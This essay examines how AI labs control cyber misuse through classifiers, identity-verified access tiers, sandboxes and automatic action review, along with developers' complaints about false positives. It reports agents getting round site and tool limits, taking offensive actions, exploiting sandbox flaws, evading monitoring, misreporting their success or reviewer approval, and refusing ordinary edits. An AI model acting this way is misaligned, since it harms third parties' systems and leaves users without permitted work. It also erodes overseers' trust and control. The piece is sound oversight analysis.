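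Anthropic is right that visible blocks help attackers probe a model's safeguards. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed and can try a variation, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 did. If the attacker gets a poor answer instead, they may assume the model isn't capable enough and give up.

An honest developer may reach the same wrong conclusion. She could spend a day debugging code that the lab had weakened on purpose, or ship it without noticing the problem. She would have no reason to complain, apply for verification or use another model. Anthropic would also lose one of its best sources of evidence about mistakes, because people cannot report a false positive they do not know about. That makes the promise of "very few false positives" hard for anyone outside the company to check.

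In security work, a deliberately weakened patch could do more harm than wasting a developer's time. It might leave a flaw open while the developer believed it was fixed. Refusing to write the patch would be safer, because the developer would know that the flaw still needed attention.

A lab can keep its detection methods private without secretly degrading its answers. It can hide which signals raised the flag, watch the account and investigate later, while still telling the user that it has blocked a request or changed the model. Some attackers will learn from these notices, so the lab may need a wider safety margin. Anthropic warned of more false positives as it refined its classifiers, and a wider margin would also affect honest users, but they would know when they had been flagged and could look for help elsewhere.

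Making the safeguard visible addressed only part of the criticism. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI development requests altogether. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research, and notifying users would not change that.

### Why verification is stronger evidence than a claim

An attacker can type "I have permission to test this system" as easily as an honest tester can. The value of any evidence about a user depends on how much more often honest people can provide it than attackers can:

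odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of honest users who can provide it / share of attackers who can)

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working exploit, of whom 900 are honest and 100 are attackers. If 80% of each group claims to have permission, 720 honest users and 80 attackers remain. Attackers are still 10% of the total, so the claims haven't helped the lab tell the groups apart. Now suppose the lab checks identities and professional records, and 90% of honest users pass but only 5% of attackers do. Then 810 honest users and 5 attackers pass, so attackers make up about 0.6% of those given access. The check also denies access to 90 honest users. These rates are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published real ones.

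An attacker can get past verification with a stolen identity or a front company, but either takes more effort than typing a false claim. Verification also gives the lab a person or organisation to hold responsible. Someone who misuses the access risks losing it, and may have given investigators a real name.

An attacker can also steal an account that has already passed the checks, so both labs combine verification with account security rules. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used a victim's API key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires many verified users to use keys that expire after seven days, and such a key would have stopped working much sooner.

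### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Users who needed the model for high-risk security work could verify their identity, and research teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work. It still prohibited all users, including verified ones, from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

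By June, OpenAI's programme had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with trusted access, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. Many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

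| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Approved individuals aged 18 or over, and approved organisations | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions |
| What OpenAI checks | Identity or organisation, planned defensive work, and other evidence of trustworthiness | Separate approval with stronger verification and access controls |
| Main uses | Triage of vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
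| General models with fewer refusals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | These and newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

The two levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or finding ways round a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%.

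Blue removed Sol's external classifiers but kept its trained refusals, so the trained refusals did nearly all the blocking of these advanced requests. In *CyberDualEval*, external filters did. A penetration tester with Blue access might see almost no improvement. Blue is more useful for defensive work that Sol's trained refusals allow but the classifiers would interrupt, though OpenAI's test did not measure how much more useful.

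At the end of November, Blue users also still faced the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An approved defender whose organisation lacks Red access must therefore choose between the newest model and an older one that refuses less. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users can get fewer refusals only in a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red.

Approval does not loosen the safeguards immediately. In an organisation, an administrator must first enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Codex users then have to turn it on before making a request, because it is off by default. This helps an organisation keep the looser safeguards away from work that does not need them, but some verified users will keep seeing blocks until they turn it on.

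Individuals need a paid plan, and they must pass an identity check and have a hardware security key, a physical device that proves its owner's identity at login. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and recovery by email. OpenAI warns that people who lose all their login methods and recovery keys may be unable to recover their accounts. That is a serious risk for an independent researcher, but an attacker would have trouble taking over the account with a stolen password.

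Even Red users may use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also forbids organisations from reselling access or building it into products for customers. Companies that want to serve customers need the separate partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical, must list the internet addresses they will connect from. If they have zero data retention, they must also set up a system that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

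### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with one level of access, which gave verified users looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. A small group of organisations that protect critical software could use Mythos through a separate programme, Project Glasswing. In an approval message from September 2, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic agreed to stop blocking work such as basic penetration testing and bug bounty research by default. The approval covered one organisation's account, but not other accounts the same team might use.

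On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all with access to Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic explained that its general models "block most cyber work" to limit what attackers can do, but defenders need the strongest tools to secure their systems.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work, including bug bounty hunters | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real | None by default |
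| Red Team Access | Testing firms and organisations' own red teams | Authorised penetration testing, attack simulation, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

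For Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists evidence that outsiders can confirm. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme and the team's experience. Anthropic usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, since an applicant could easily fake either.

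Specialized Access is narrower. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A company does not qualify just by running a power station, because most of its defensive work needs only the first tier.

All three tiers forbid mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic presents these as examples, so there may be others. The list does not mention hiding from security software, which a red team may need to simulate and which Anthropic's classifiers treat as prohibited on Fable. A team whose contracts require this would have to ask which tier, if any, permits it.

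A written prohibition is also weaker than a block. Helton, whose approval excluded ransomware, thought the remaining controls were more of a suggestion than "a hard security control". He describes only his own experience of the older single-level programme, but his account explains why Anthropic still wants to monitor people it has verified.

The security conditions follow the same pattern as the identity checks. Defense users need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all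 its workspaces lose programme access until it is back within the limit.

By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data so that people can review automated safety flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use the programme with zero data retention for their own security work. Anthropic plans to let other eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

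An organization that Anthropic has already approved needs a second approval to serve clients. With it, a testing firm may have its own staff run Claude and give the client a finished report, and customers may use a defensive product that does not let them direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, because the person prompting would no longer be the person Anthropic had verified.

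### Permission for a particular target

A verified user may still lack permission to test a given target. If an employee of an accredited testing firm gives the agent the address of a company that never hired the firm, the test is unauthorised even though the firm's documents are valid.

Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation describes the team's process but does not give Anthropic a list of permitted targets to check each command against.

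Trusted Access determines which models a user may reach, but OpenAI warns developers that it does not configure their "tools, environment, or engagement scope". The customer has to tell the agent which systems it may test and stop it from touching others. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, but this helps only if those limits are correct.

Labs have accepted that some verified users will exceed their permission, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of removal to limit the damage. Reading every contract and checking that each client owns the systems named in it would be slow, and clients might not want an AI company to see their contracts. The list of systems could also be out of date before the test began, because large companies add and remove servers constantly.

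### Objections to verified access

Security workers have good reason to worry about privacy, because their prompts may include a client's confidential code, evidence from an intrusion or an unpatched flaw. If the lab keeps this material, its staff may see it and a thief may steal it. Specialists who join the programme accept closer surveillance, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) noted, but they don't necessarily get the models without filters that it described, since Anthropic warns that verified users may still meet blocks.

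Anthropic says it needs to retain data to detect misuse by people with unusually powerful access. This argument is strongest for Red Team users, who can ask for exploits, and weaker for a Defense user who mainly analyses malware. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, said that customers with zero data retention were not eligible, but some can now join without giving it up.

Delay is easier to reduce. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Helton waited a few days under the earlier system, and a researcher who wrote for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Both applicants were approved, so their experience was probably better than average.

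Even two days is too long for a company that discovers an intruder on Friday evening. It could avoid the delay by applying before it needs help, but small companies without security staff are less likely to apply early. Anthropic gives qualified applicants a lower tier while it considers them for the higher one, which lets a red team start some of its defensive work.

Independent researchers face tighter limits. Anthropic offers them only Defense Access, and OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Red. A bug bounty hunter may therefore be able to use the model to confirm a flaw but not to develop a full exploit, even though a company may pay more for proof of what the flaw allows. The labs understandably prefer organisations, which can supervise staff, issue controlled devices and carry out background checks. But some of the best researchers work alone, and dishonest people can also set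 up companies.

Some applicants also fail without learning why. In June, the developer yurukusa wrote that Anthropic often declined individuals automatically, but gave no figures. Anthropic has since opened a tier to individuals and now lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, and it admitted that its own technical error had removed some Blue users' access. Its current process may offer another attempt, but support staff still cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant has little chance to correct the evidence.

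Foreign organisations face further obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

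A government could order a local company to hand over its account, and no identity check would prevent that. But a hospital in that country may need protection from the same government's hackers. The US government's part in Specialized Access also gives it influence over which foreign infrastructure gets the strongest tools. The Fable 5 suspension gives foreign defenders reason to doubt that their access will last. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad, but it has not published the criteria or the number of organisations refused.

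The same concern applies within the United States. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that labs now help decide which defenders get a competitive advantage. A security company with early access can find more flaws and win customers from a rival still waiting for approval. The rival cannot easily tell whether the lab judged it a risk or had not yet reached its application. In its April action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and access for only a few organisations. The open application routes introduced since then are fairer than private invitations, but the labs still set the rules and decide each application.

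Verification also works poorly for engineers who do not think of themselves as security staff, such as a database administrator who checks a suspicious login twice a year or a web developer who tests one flaw before installing a patch. They are unlikely to look for a cyber programme, and in a large company they cannot join Anthropic's on their own, because a company administrator has to apply and then assign the access.

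Both labs say that ordinary secure development needs no special approval. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for developers who regularly do work close to security, and sets no default limit on how many can have it. That would help an organisation whose developers are often blocked. But on Anthropic's Team plans, access applies to everyone, including employees who never need it, so an attacker who steals any of their accounts gets looser safeguards. For someone who needs help with a security task twice a year, a more precise classifier would help more than an identity check.

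## Limiting what the agent can reach

Restricting the files, networks and credentials an agent can use is another way to draw the line, besides classifying requests and checking users' identities. An agent with no network access cannot scan a stranger's server, whether its user is a penetration tester or a criminal, so nobody has to guess what the user intends.

The main tool for limiting what an agent can reach is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the programs the agent runs. The agent can work freely inside the boundary but needs permission to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as safer and more effective than asking the user to approve each action.

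### Default limits in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates two controls in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI chose restrictive defaults to reduce data theft, accidental changes to system files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

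The table shows the defaults for agents on a developer's own machine.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and temporary folders | The same, once the sandbox is on |
| Network access for commands | Off | With the sandbox on, each new site needs approval |
| Protected files inside the project | The repository's history and Codex's own settings | Claude Code's own settings, startup files and parts of the repository's configuration |

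Protecting these files matters because an agent that could edit its own settings could give itself more access. A drawback of Codex's protection is that saving a change to the repository's history requires approval.

Without the sandbox, Claude Code relies on permission rules. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or runs commands that could modify the system. The sandbox does not run directly on Windows, where Sophos recorded its alerts, so Windows users can use it only by running Claude Code inside a Linux environment.

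Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and some add-on programs run with the user's full access. Anthropic advises anyone who wants one boundary around all of these to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer.

Both companies also offer agents that run in the cloud, Codex in an isolated container and Claude Code in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access. Anthropic lets a cloud session push changes only to the branch it is working on, and logs everything the session does. A bad change can still reach that branch, but somebody has to merge it before it affects the main version.

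### Site allowlists and narrow credentials

OpenAI launched Codex's cloud version with no network access during tasks. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves, partly because an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a library that isn't installed. OpenAI now lets them open the network for each project, either completely or only to an allowlist of sites.

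In the version of Codex that runs on a developer's machine, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate allowlist feature. That feature blocks every outside site the user has not allowed, and a rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it. It also blocks most addresses on the developer's own machine and private network, which would otherwise be convenient targets for a hijacked agent.

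An allowlist of site names can stop an agent from sending data to an unknown server, but it may miss a transfer to the wrong account on an allowed site. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, checks the site's name but does not normally read the encrypted traffic. If a developer allows a cloud storage provider so that the agent can back up a database, the rule may also let the agent send data to an attacker's account at that provider.

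Narrow credentials help with this problem. A key that can write only to the company's backup folder can't be used to upload the data elsewhere, and if it expires after an hour, a thief has little time to use it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent receives a limited credential, and a service outside the sandbox exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token when needed. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

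On a developer's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials. Users can block particular files or mask them. With masking, a command gets a placeholder, and the sandbox substitutes the real key only in requests to approved sites. Masking would have limited the damage in Fishbein's case, where an agent copied every stored secret to get one token, because the copy would have contained placeholders for any secrets the user had masked. But Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to remember them all.

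### Approval prompts and automatic review

A sandbox needs some way to let legitimate work through. The simplest is to ask the user, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. They may still be reading each one, since a perfectly careful user would accept 99.9% if only one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous action. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

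OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative in which a second Codex agent decides whether the main agent can act outside its sandbox. The sandbox itself stays the same. When the main agent proposes such an action, for instance contacting a blocked site, Codex sends the reviewer the action and a short record of the conversation and recent commands, but not the main agent's private reasoning. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

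OpenAI designed the reviewer to stop actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security for a long time and causing irreversible damage. Low- and medium-risk actions can usually go ahead. High-risk actions need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and the policy always denies critical ones.

After a denial, Codex tells the main agent that it must find a safer approach or ask the user, and not pursue the same result by another route. This addresses the behaviour that interested Sophos, in which Codex tried a different tool after a download was blocked. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user can ask for one more review of a denied action, but the reviewer may deny it again.

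Automatic review examines only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so an agent can do anything the sandbox allows without being reviewed. A broad exception makes the sandbox less useful. For example, OpenAI warns against a rule that allows every Python program, since Python can do almost anything. OpenAI also says the reviewer can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it.

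Claude Code's auto mode also uses a model instead of the user to review commands. If the sandbox is on, the agent must name any extra sites that a command needs. The model reviews the command and the sites together, and if it approves them, the access applies only to that command.

Like the misuse classifiers, these reviewers can see what the user asked for but often cannot tell whether the target's owner agreed. This gap is most dangerous with models trained for security work. According to the blog post *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, OpenAI gave these models their own defaults in an August 2026 Codex update: write access limited to the project, approval on request, and automatic review where available. Verified users of these models get fewer refusals, so it makes sense to restrict the agent's environment more tightly.

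OpenAI advises companies that build their own agents on its models to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs, deny unauthorised actions, and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to review. In a penetration test, for example, the software can refuse connections to any server not named in the contract, even if the agent judges the connection sensible. OpenAI also recommends independent limits on file and network access, which still apply if the review misses something.

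Its advice is to "fail closed" when review is unavailable, meaning to deny the action. This can block a legitimate release if the reviewer crashes. Allowing the action would be worse for sensitive security work, because an attacker could get an action through by making the reviewer fail. A company might reasonably make an exception for harmless actions, such as reading a public web page.

### One deployment under these limits

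Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to put a new version of an online shop on a staging server. She has turned on the sandbox and left its other settings alone.

| Step | What happens | Smallest change that lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code and run its tests | Usually works | None |
| Download a missing library | The agent waits for approval of the download site | Put that site on the allowlist |
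| Build the app with Docker, a packaging tool | May fail | Run the specific Docker command outside the sandbox |
| Update the staging database | Fails with most database software | Run that update outside the sandbox |
| Copy the files to the server over SSH, a remote login system | Fails | Run the copy outside the sandbox |
| Adjust the cloud settings with Terraform | May fail if Terraform needs to write outside the project | Allow writing to the one folder it needs |
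| Check that the shop loads | The agent waits for approval of the staging address | Put that address on the allowlist |

The database and SSH steps fail because sandboxed commands must reach the network through a proxy, an intermediary program that checks each destination. Most database software and the ordinary SSH program do not use the proxy and try to connect directly, which the sandbox prevents, so adding the server to the allowlist does not help.

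When a command fails in this way, Claude Code may ask to repeat it outside the sandbox. If the developer agrees, the command runs with her full access, so the sandbox doesn't protect her while the agent changes the database and the server, which are the riskier parts of the job. An organisation can disable these retries, but then the agent stops and someone else has to finish the deployment.

It may be better to let the agent prepare the release and have a separate system install it. That system would hold a credential for the staging server only and would start after a person had approved the changes. The agent would never need the credential. However, if an installation failed, the agent could no longer read the error and try again unless the other system passed the error back.

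Codex's cloud version divides the work similarly. It can install the necessary libraries during setup, and the agent can then edit and test the shop offline. But it removes any deployment key stored as a secret before the agent starts, so the agent cannot use that key to deploy.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuration and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Deployment needs both, so sandboxing suits agents that write code much better than agents that deploy it. Developers who deploy frequently have the strongest reason to turn sandboxing off.

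### Agents that overstep during honest work

An agent can do harm by carrying out a harmful task for a malicious user. It can also do harm during a legitimate task, by going further than the user wanted or had authority to permit. In the second case, banning the user would achieve nothing, and a classifier that checked the original request would not flag it.

Some of this harm happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. A sandbox would not have protected those edits, because they were in the folder where the agent was allowed to write. Saving versions often, as OpenAI recommends, at least makes such edits recoverable.

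More serious cases affect other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on the internet:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
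- getting round limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites where Claude took unintended actions belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considered the effects of the known cases minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It left out the organisations' names and many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's assessment hard to check.

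Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded partly by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations. A less drastic limit might have prevented the false tip. OpenAI advises Codex users to restrict agents to safe HTTP methods, which are meant for reading information, not changing it. This rule lets an agent read a police website but prevents it from submitting most forms there. It would do less to stop an agent from reading data it should have paid for.

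Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than incidents from cybersecurity evaluations that it had disclosed in July. In those incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had kept trying to solve its assigned exercises, had not hidden its actions, and had sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that harm was more likely. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to enforce a test's limits outside the model, since describing the situation more clearly did not prevent the offensive actions.

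Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed records of recent tests that used its sandbox software. It found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find that models had exploited mistakes in the sandbox's configuration. None of these incidents compromised outside systems.

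### How often agents overstep

According to Anthropic's September figure, Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in less than 0.01% of outputs, but a long coding session can contain hundreds of outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, about 2% of sessions with 200 independent outputs would include at least one workaround. The true share is probably lower, because the published rate is an upper limit and a model that works around a control once may do so several times in the same session.

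*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real coding sessions analysed by Transluce, an outside research organisation. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged changes into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The study covered different models and behaviour from Anthropic's study, so the similar percentages do not confirm each other. But they suggest that a team running many sessions a day should expect to encounter such behaviour.

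On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October, because it judged the model too unreliable. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reported that the model exceeded its instructions without checking back.

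These two faults are worse together. A user can correct an agent that goes too far and admits it, but may not discover the problem if the agent gives a false account. Logs kept outside the agent are valuable because they record the commands themselves. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a stricter sandbox, but that would have made it harder for the model to complete difficult tasks without help, which was its main advantage.

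Test results may exaggerate the problem in some models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look less careful than it would be with a customer. This does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, since the comparison concerned averages and a rare mistake on a real system can still do serious damage.

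### Who controls the limits

The advantage of a sandbox is that it does not depend on the model's judgement. The operating system applies the same restrictions, such as blocking a connection, even if the agent misunderstands a request, ignores an instruction, believes a cover story or obeys text that an attacker planted in a web page.

Users can usually remove the restrictions on what an agent can reach. Codex has a setting that turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts, though OpenAI labels it dangerous and does not recommend it. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, and by default it runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox cannot start. In one of the Sophos cases, the user had turned off permission requests before Claude Code read the browser's credential store.

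Employers can prevent their staff from turning off the sandbox. In Claude Code, administrators can require the sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it, and block retries outside it. OpenAI allows its own employees to run Codex only in modes that keep the sandbox on. These rules work because the company controls the software and its configuration, so they don't restrict independent developers or criminals, who control their own.

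For the same reason, local limits do little against an attacker who owns the machine, who can add a victim's address to the allowlist, supply stolen credentials and approve every prompt. The GTG-1002 operators built their own software around Claude Code, so they could decide what the agents could reach. An intruder who has taken over a developer's computer is in a similar position. The suspected North Korean hackers who changed the settings of victims' coding agents were already inside the companies. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from editing its settings, but this does not stop an intruder who can edit the files directly.

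Cloud sessions give the lab more control, since it owns the machine and can keep the logs. But users can still open the network for legitimate work, and an attacker can avoid the restrictions by running the agent somewhere else.

Audit logs help people reconstruct what happened, though they don't limit what the agent can reach. Codex can record each command's result, whether the action was approved, and whether a person or a configuration rule approved it. Such records would have given Elastic's analysts another clue about the Mac whose activity they could not explain. Codex exports these records only if someone turns the feature on.

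## False positives reported in ordinary development

Developers usually report mistaken blocks in the public issue trackers for Codex and Claude Code or on product forums. They can describe their work and quote the message they received, but they can't see which system intervened or what triggered it. Many blame "the classifier" for every interruption, including some that came from other systems or that the lab intended.

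### Three kinds of error

A misuse classifier, which classifies the text of a conversation, can mislabel ordinary work as an attack. The user cannot overrule it, and a false positive may lead to a refusal, a delay, a switch to a weaker model, or a warning about the whole account.

An approval reviewer, such as the second agent that reviews actions at the boundary of Codex's sandbox, can misjudge an action. OpenAI wants this agent to keep private data from untrusted destinations, so it has to judge which destinations to trust. A wrong denial blocks only that action, and the user can ask for another review.

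A lab can also block legitimate work on purpose, as a matter of policy. In early April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun refusing exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had helped with days before. One user, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time.

Anthropic probably intended the change, though it looked like a fault to users. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk work. In a later version, Anthropic tells users they may need verified access to validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests. A more accurate classifier would block Becker's sessions more reliably, so people in his position need an exemption or a different policy.

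Some blocks could be either mistakes or intended policy. Helton was blocked in April 2026 after he asked Claude Code to find "interesting patterns" in new options for configuring Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone changes a repository. Developers use hooks to run tests, but intruders can also use them to run malicious code. Helton writes about red-team work and doesn't say what he wanted the patterns for, so an outsider can't tell whether the classifier misjudged a harmless question or correctly applied a strict rule.

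Other refusals may not involve any of these systems. In April, some of Claude Code's subagents read a few files and then declined to edit them. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* attributes this to three sentences that Anthropic adds whenever the agent reads a file. According to the post, the model took them as an order not to change the code. If the blogger's explanation is right, adjusting the cyber classifier would not have helped these users.

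### GPT-5.3-Codex users rerouted in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, with safeguards that could send suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. When it announced verified access the same day, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers.

A week later, a Pro subscriber described the effect in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post. Codex had worked normally in the morning, then became much slower and "got very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The post doesn't describe the task.

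Developers discussing the problem at the time attributed some of the flags to an OpenAI bug that had mistakenly marked people for cyber abuse, which the company appeared to have fixed. They did not say how many people were affected. The fix may not have worked for everyone, because a follow-up comment on the *Ask HN* post reported that "it's back today", apparently meaning the rerouting, even though the user had verified their identity.

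OpenAI told rerouted users that they could regain access by verifying their identity. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, also quotes a plan to add notices to every version of Codex telling users when a check had changed their model. Until those notices arrived, a developer who didn't read the logs could easily have blamed the new model for answers that came from the old one.

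Identity verification suits security professionals whom the classifier correctly places in a restricted category. It is a poor remedy for a false positive because it asks people to hand over identity documents to correct the classifier's mistake.

### Claude Code blocks in spring 2026

Three of the best-known Claude Code complaints concern work on developers' own devices or software. The developer yurukusa collected them in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), a guide updated on June 3. Yurukusa has a commercial interest in making such problems look serious, since the guide promotes a paid digest about them, but it gives the issue numbers.

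Issue #64405 involved flashing firmware, or writing a device's built-in software to its memory. The work included setting eFuses, on-chip switches that can be set only once. Manufacturers use them to store keys or to make a device accept only approved software. Issue #61185 came from a system administrator running routine audit commands, and issue #63751 came from a developer hardening their own software against attack.

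Claude Code blocked all three with messages about cyber safeguards or the Usage Policy. According to yurukusa, Anthropic's misuse classifier was responsible. The wording of the messages makes this likely, though Anthropic has not confirmed it for these cases. Software hardening and most system audits fit Anthropic's description of benign work. Firmware flashing is not on its published lists, but hardware makers document the procedure for their customers.

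Blocks often continued after the message that triggered them, as in Claude Code issue #62071, and yurukusa reports that even "ok" or "continue" could fail. Users had to abandon the session and pay for the tokens needed to explain the project again, which disrupts someone halfway through a batch of circuit boards more than one refused request would.

All three issues were still open on June 3, and Anthropic has not announced a fix for any of them. Its closest public statement came a week later, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". That statement concerned the safeguard on AI development requests, not firmware or audits. Anthropic has since reported fewer blocks on newer models, but it has not reported results for these tasks.

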